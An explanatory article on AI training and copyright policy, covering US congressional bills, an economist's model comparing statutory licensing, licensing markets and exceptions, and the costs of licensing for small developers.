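Congress is considering copyright in both stand-alone bills and broader ones. The TRAIN Act deals only with access to training records, so a group can support it without taking a position on anything else. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act would make developers liable for training on copyrighted works, but that section comes some 280 pages into a draft that also aims to replace many state AI laws with a single set of federal rules.

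A bill like that lets negotiators trade one subject for another. A record label might accept the loss of state laws on frontier models in exchange for the right to sue over training. AI companies might accept federal safety rules if the copyright section were removed. The second trade looks easier now because the White House has asked Congress to stay out of the fair use question.

Such trades have precedents. The NO FAKES Act and the failed Cruz–Blackburn compromise both paired protection for performers' voices with limits on state laws.

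Bundling can also bring in people who own no copyright. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act would make developers liable for training on copyrighted material and, as its name suggests, also covers personal data. Someone whose medical details appeared in a training set would have a reason to campaign alongside a novelist.

### An economist compares four rules

The European Parliament's legal affairs committee asked the economist Christian Peukert to compare the main options. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025) starts from the idea that AI needs a steady flow of new human work. Paying for old work cannot create more of it, so Peukert sees the purpose of payment as keeping people creating.

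The model begins with how much users value an AI system:

*A* = *σ*^*γ* × *D* × *μ*^*m*

Here *D* is the stock of existing works and *σ* is the share that developers may use. The exponent *γ* sets how much value falls when part of the stock is unavailable. If *γ* were 2, access to half of all works would give users only a quarter of the value. The freshness term *μ* is the amount of new work divided by the amount that goes out of date, capped at 1, and *m* sets how much freshness matters.

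In Peukert's model, AI companies pay creators a percentage of their revenue. A higher percentage funds more new work, but only until *μ* reaches 1. After that, it only raises prices and administrative costs. Peukert adds up the benefits to users, AI companies and creators, then subtracts the costs of creating the extra work and running the system.

The table gives Peukert's yearly estimates. The last column is not part of the model; it follows from how each rule would work.

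| Rule | Total benefit | Creators' income after the cost of extra work | What developers would have to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory licence: anyone may train, for a fee set by an authority | $98.8 billion | About $3 million | Revenue, plus enough about the data to divide the money |
| Licensing market: developers need permission | $84.6 billion | About $32.2 billion | Whatever each contract requires |
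| Exception: anyone may train for free | $79.8 billion | None | Nothing, without a separate law |
| Exception with an opt-out | $73.9 billion | None | Nothing, unless a law lets owners check that developers obey |

Statutory licensing ranks first because developers can use every work at a low price, and users get nearly all the benefit. The opt-out, which is roughly the EU's current rule, ranks last because it removes some works without paying for new ones.

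Peukert expects creators to favour a statutory licence with high royalties, but the Digital Creators Coalition and the News/Media Alliance have strongly opposed one. In the table, moving from a market to the model's ideal statutory licence would cut creators' net income from $32.2 billion to almost nothing, which may explain the opposition. However, the model treats creators as a single group, and those who never get an offer earn nothing in a licensing market either.

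The figures depend on uncertain assumptions, and Peukert says they illustrate the model and are not policy advice. Four studies of stock-photo platforms found that contributions fell by about a fifth after AI arrived, but photographers on those sites may not behave like novelists or reporters. The model also holds technical progress fixed, but if developers learn to do more with less new human work, there is less reason to pay for it. The authority might also set the wrong fee. Peukert finds that a fee slightly too low does more harm than one slightly too high, so regulators should lean towards a higher fee.

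A statutory licence wouldn't automatically produce much disclosure. An authority needs only a company's accounts to collect a percentage of its revenue. It needs to know about training data to divide the money fairly, and Peukert thinks tracking each work is unrealistic. Peukert therefore recommends that regulators consider mandatory reports on training data, how often companies retrain their models, and where the royalties go. Peukert and an earlier study for the Parliament both call for audits to verify what companies report, which would mainly help creators check their payments.

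### Who can afford to pay?

Large developers can absorb licensing costs more easily than small ones. Anthropic is paying its settlement in four instalments of $300 million to $450 million each. The last two fall due early if it raises at least $5 billion from investors or $10 billion by listing on the stock market. Very few AI companies can raise that much. Buying and scanning millions of printed books is a cheaper lawful route, but a university laboratory or small start-up still could not afford it.

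Free material is a limited substitute. Peukert mentions one attempt to build an image collection entirely from the public domain, which produced 12.4 million captioned pictures. LAION-5B, collected from the open web, lists about five billion.

How much licensing favours large companies depends on how developers pay. Private deals are hardest on newcomers, because a developer needs lawyers to negotiate each contract however few customers it has. Developers also save effort by dealing only with the biggest rightsholders, which leaves out small owners and makes the training data less varied. Australia's quota could be especially hard on start-ups if every developer needed the same number of deals. Paying a percentage of revenue, as in Yahoo's collective licence, is much easier for them. A statutory licence could extend the same terms to every developer and every work.
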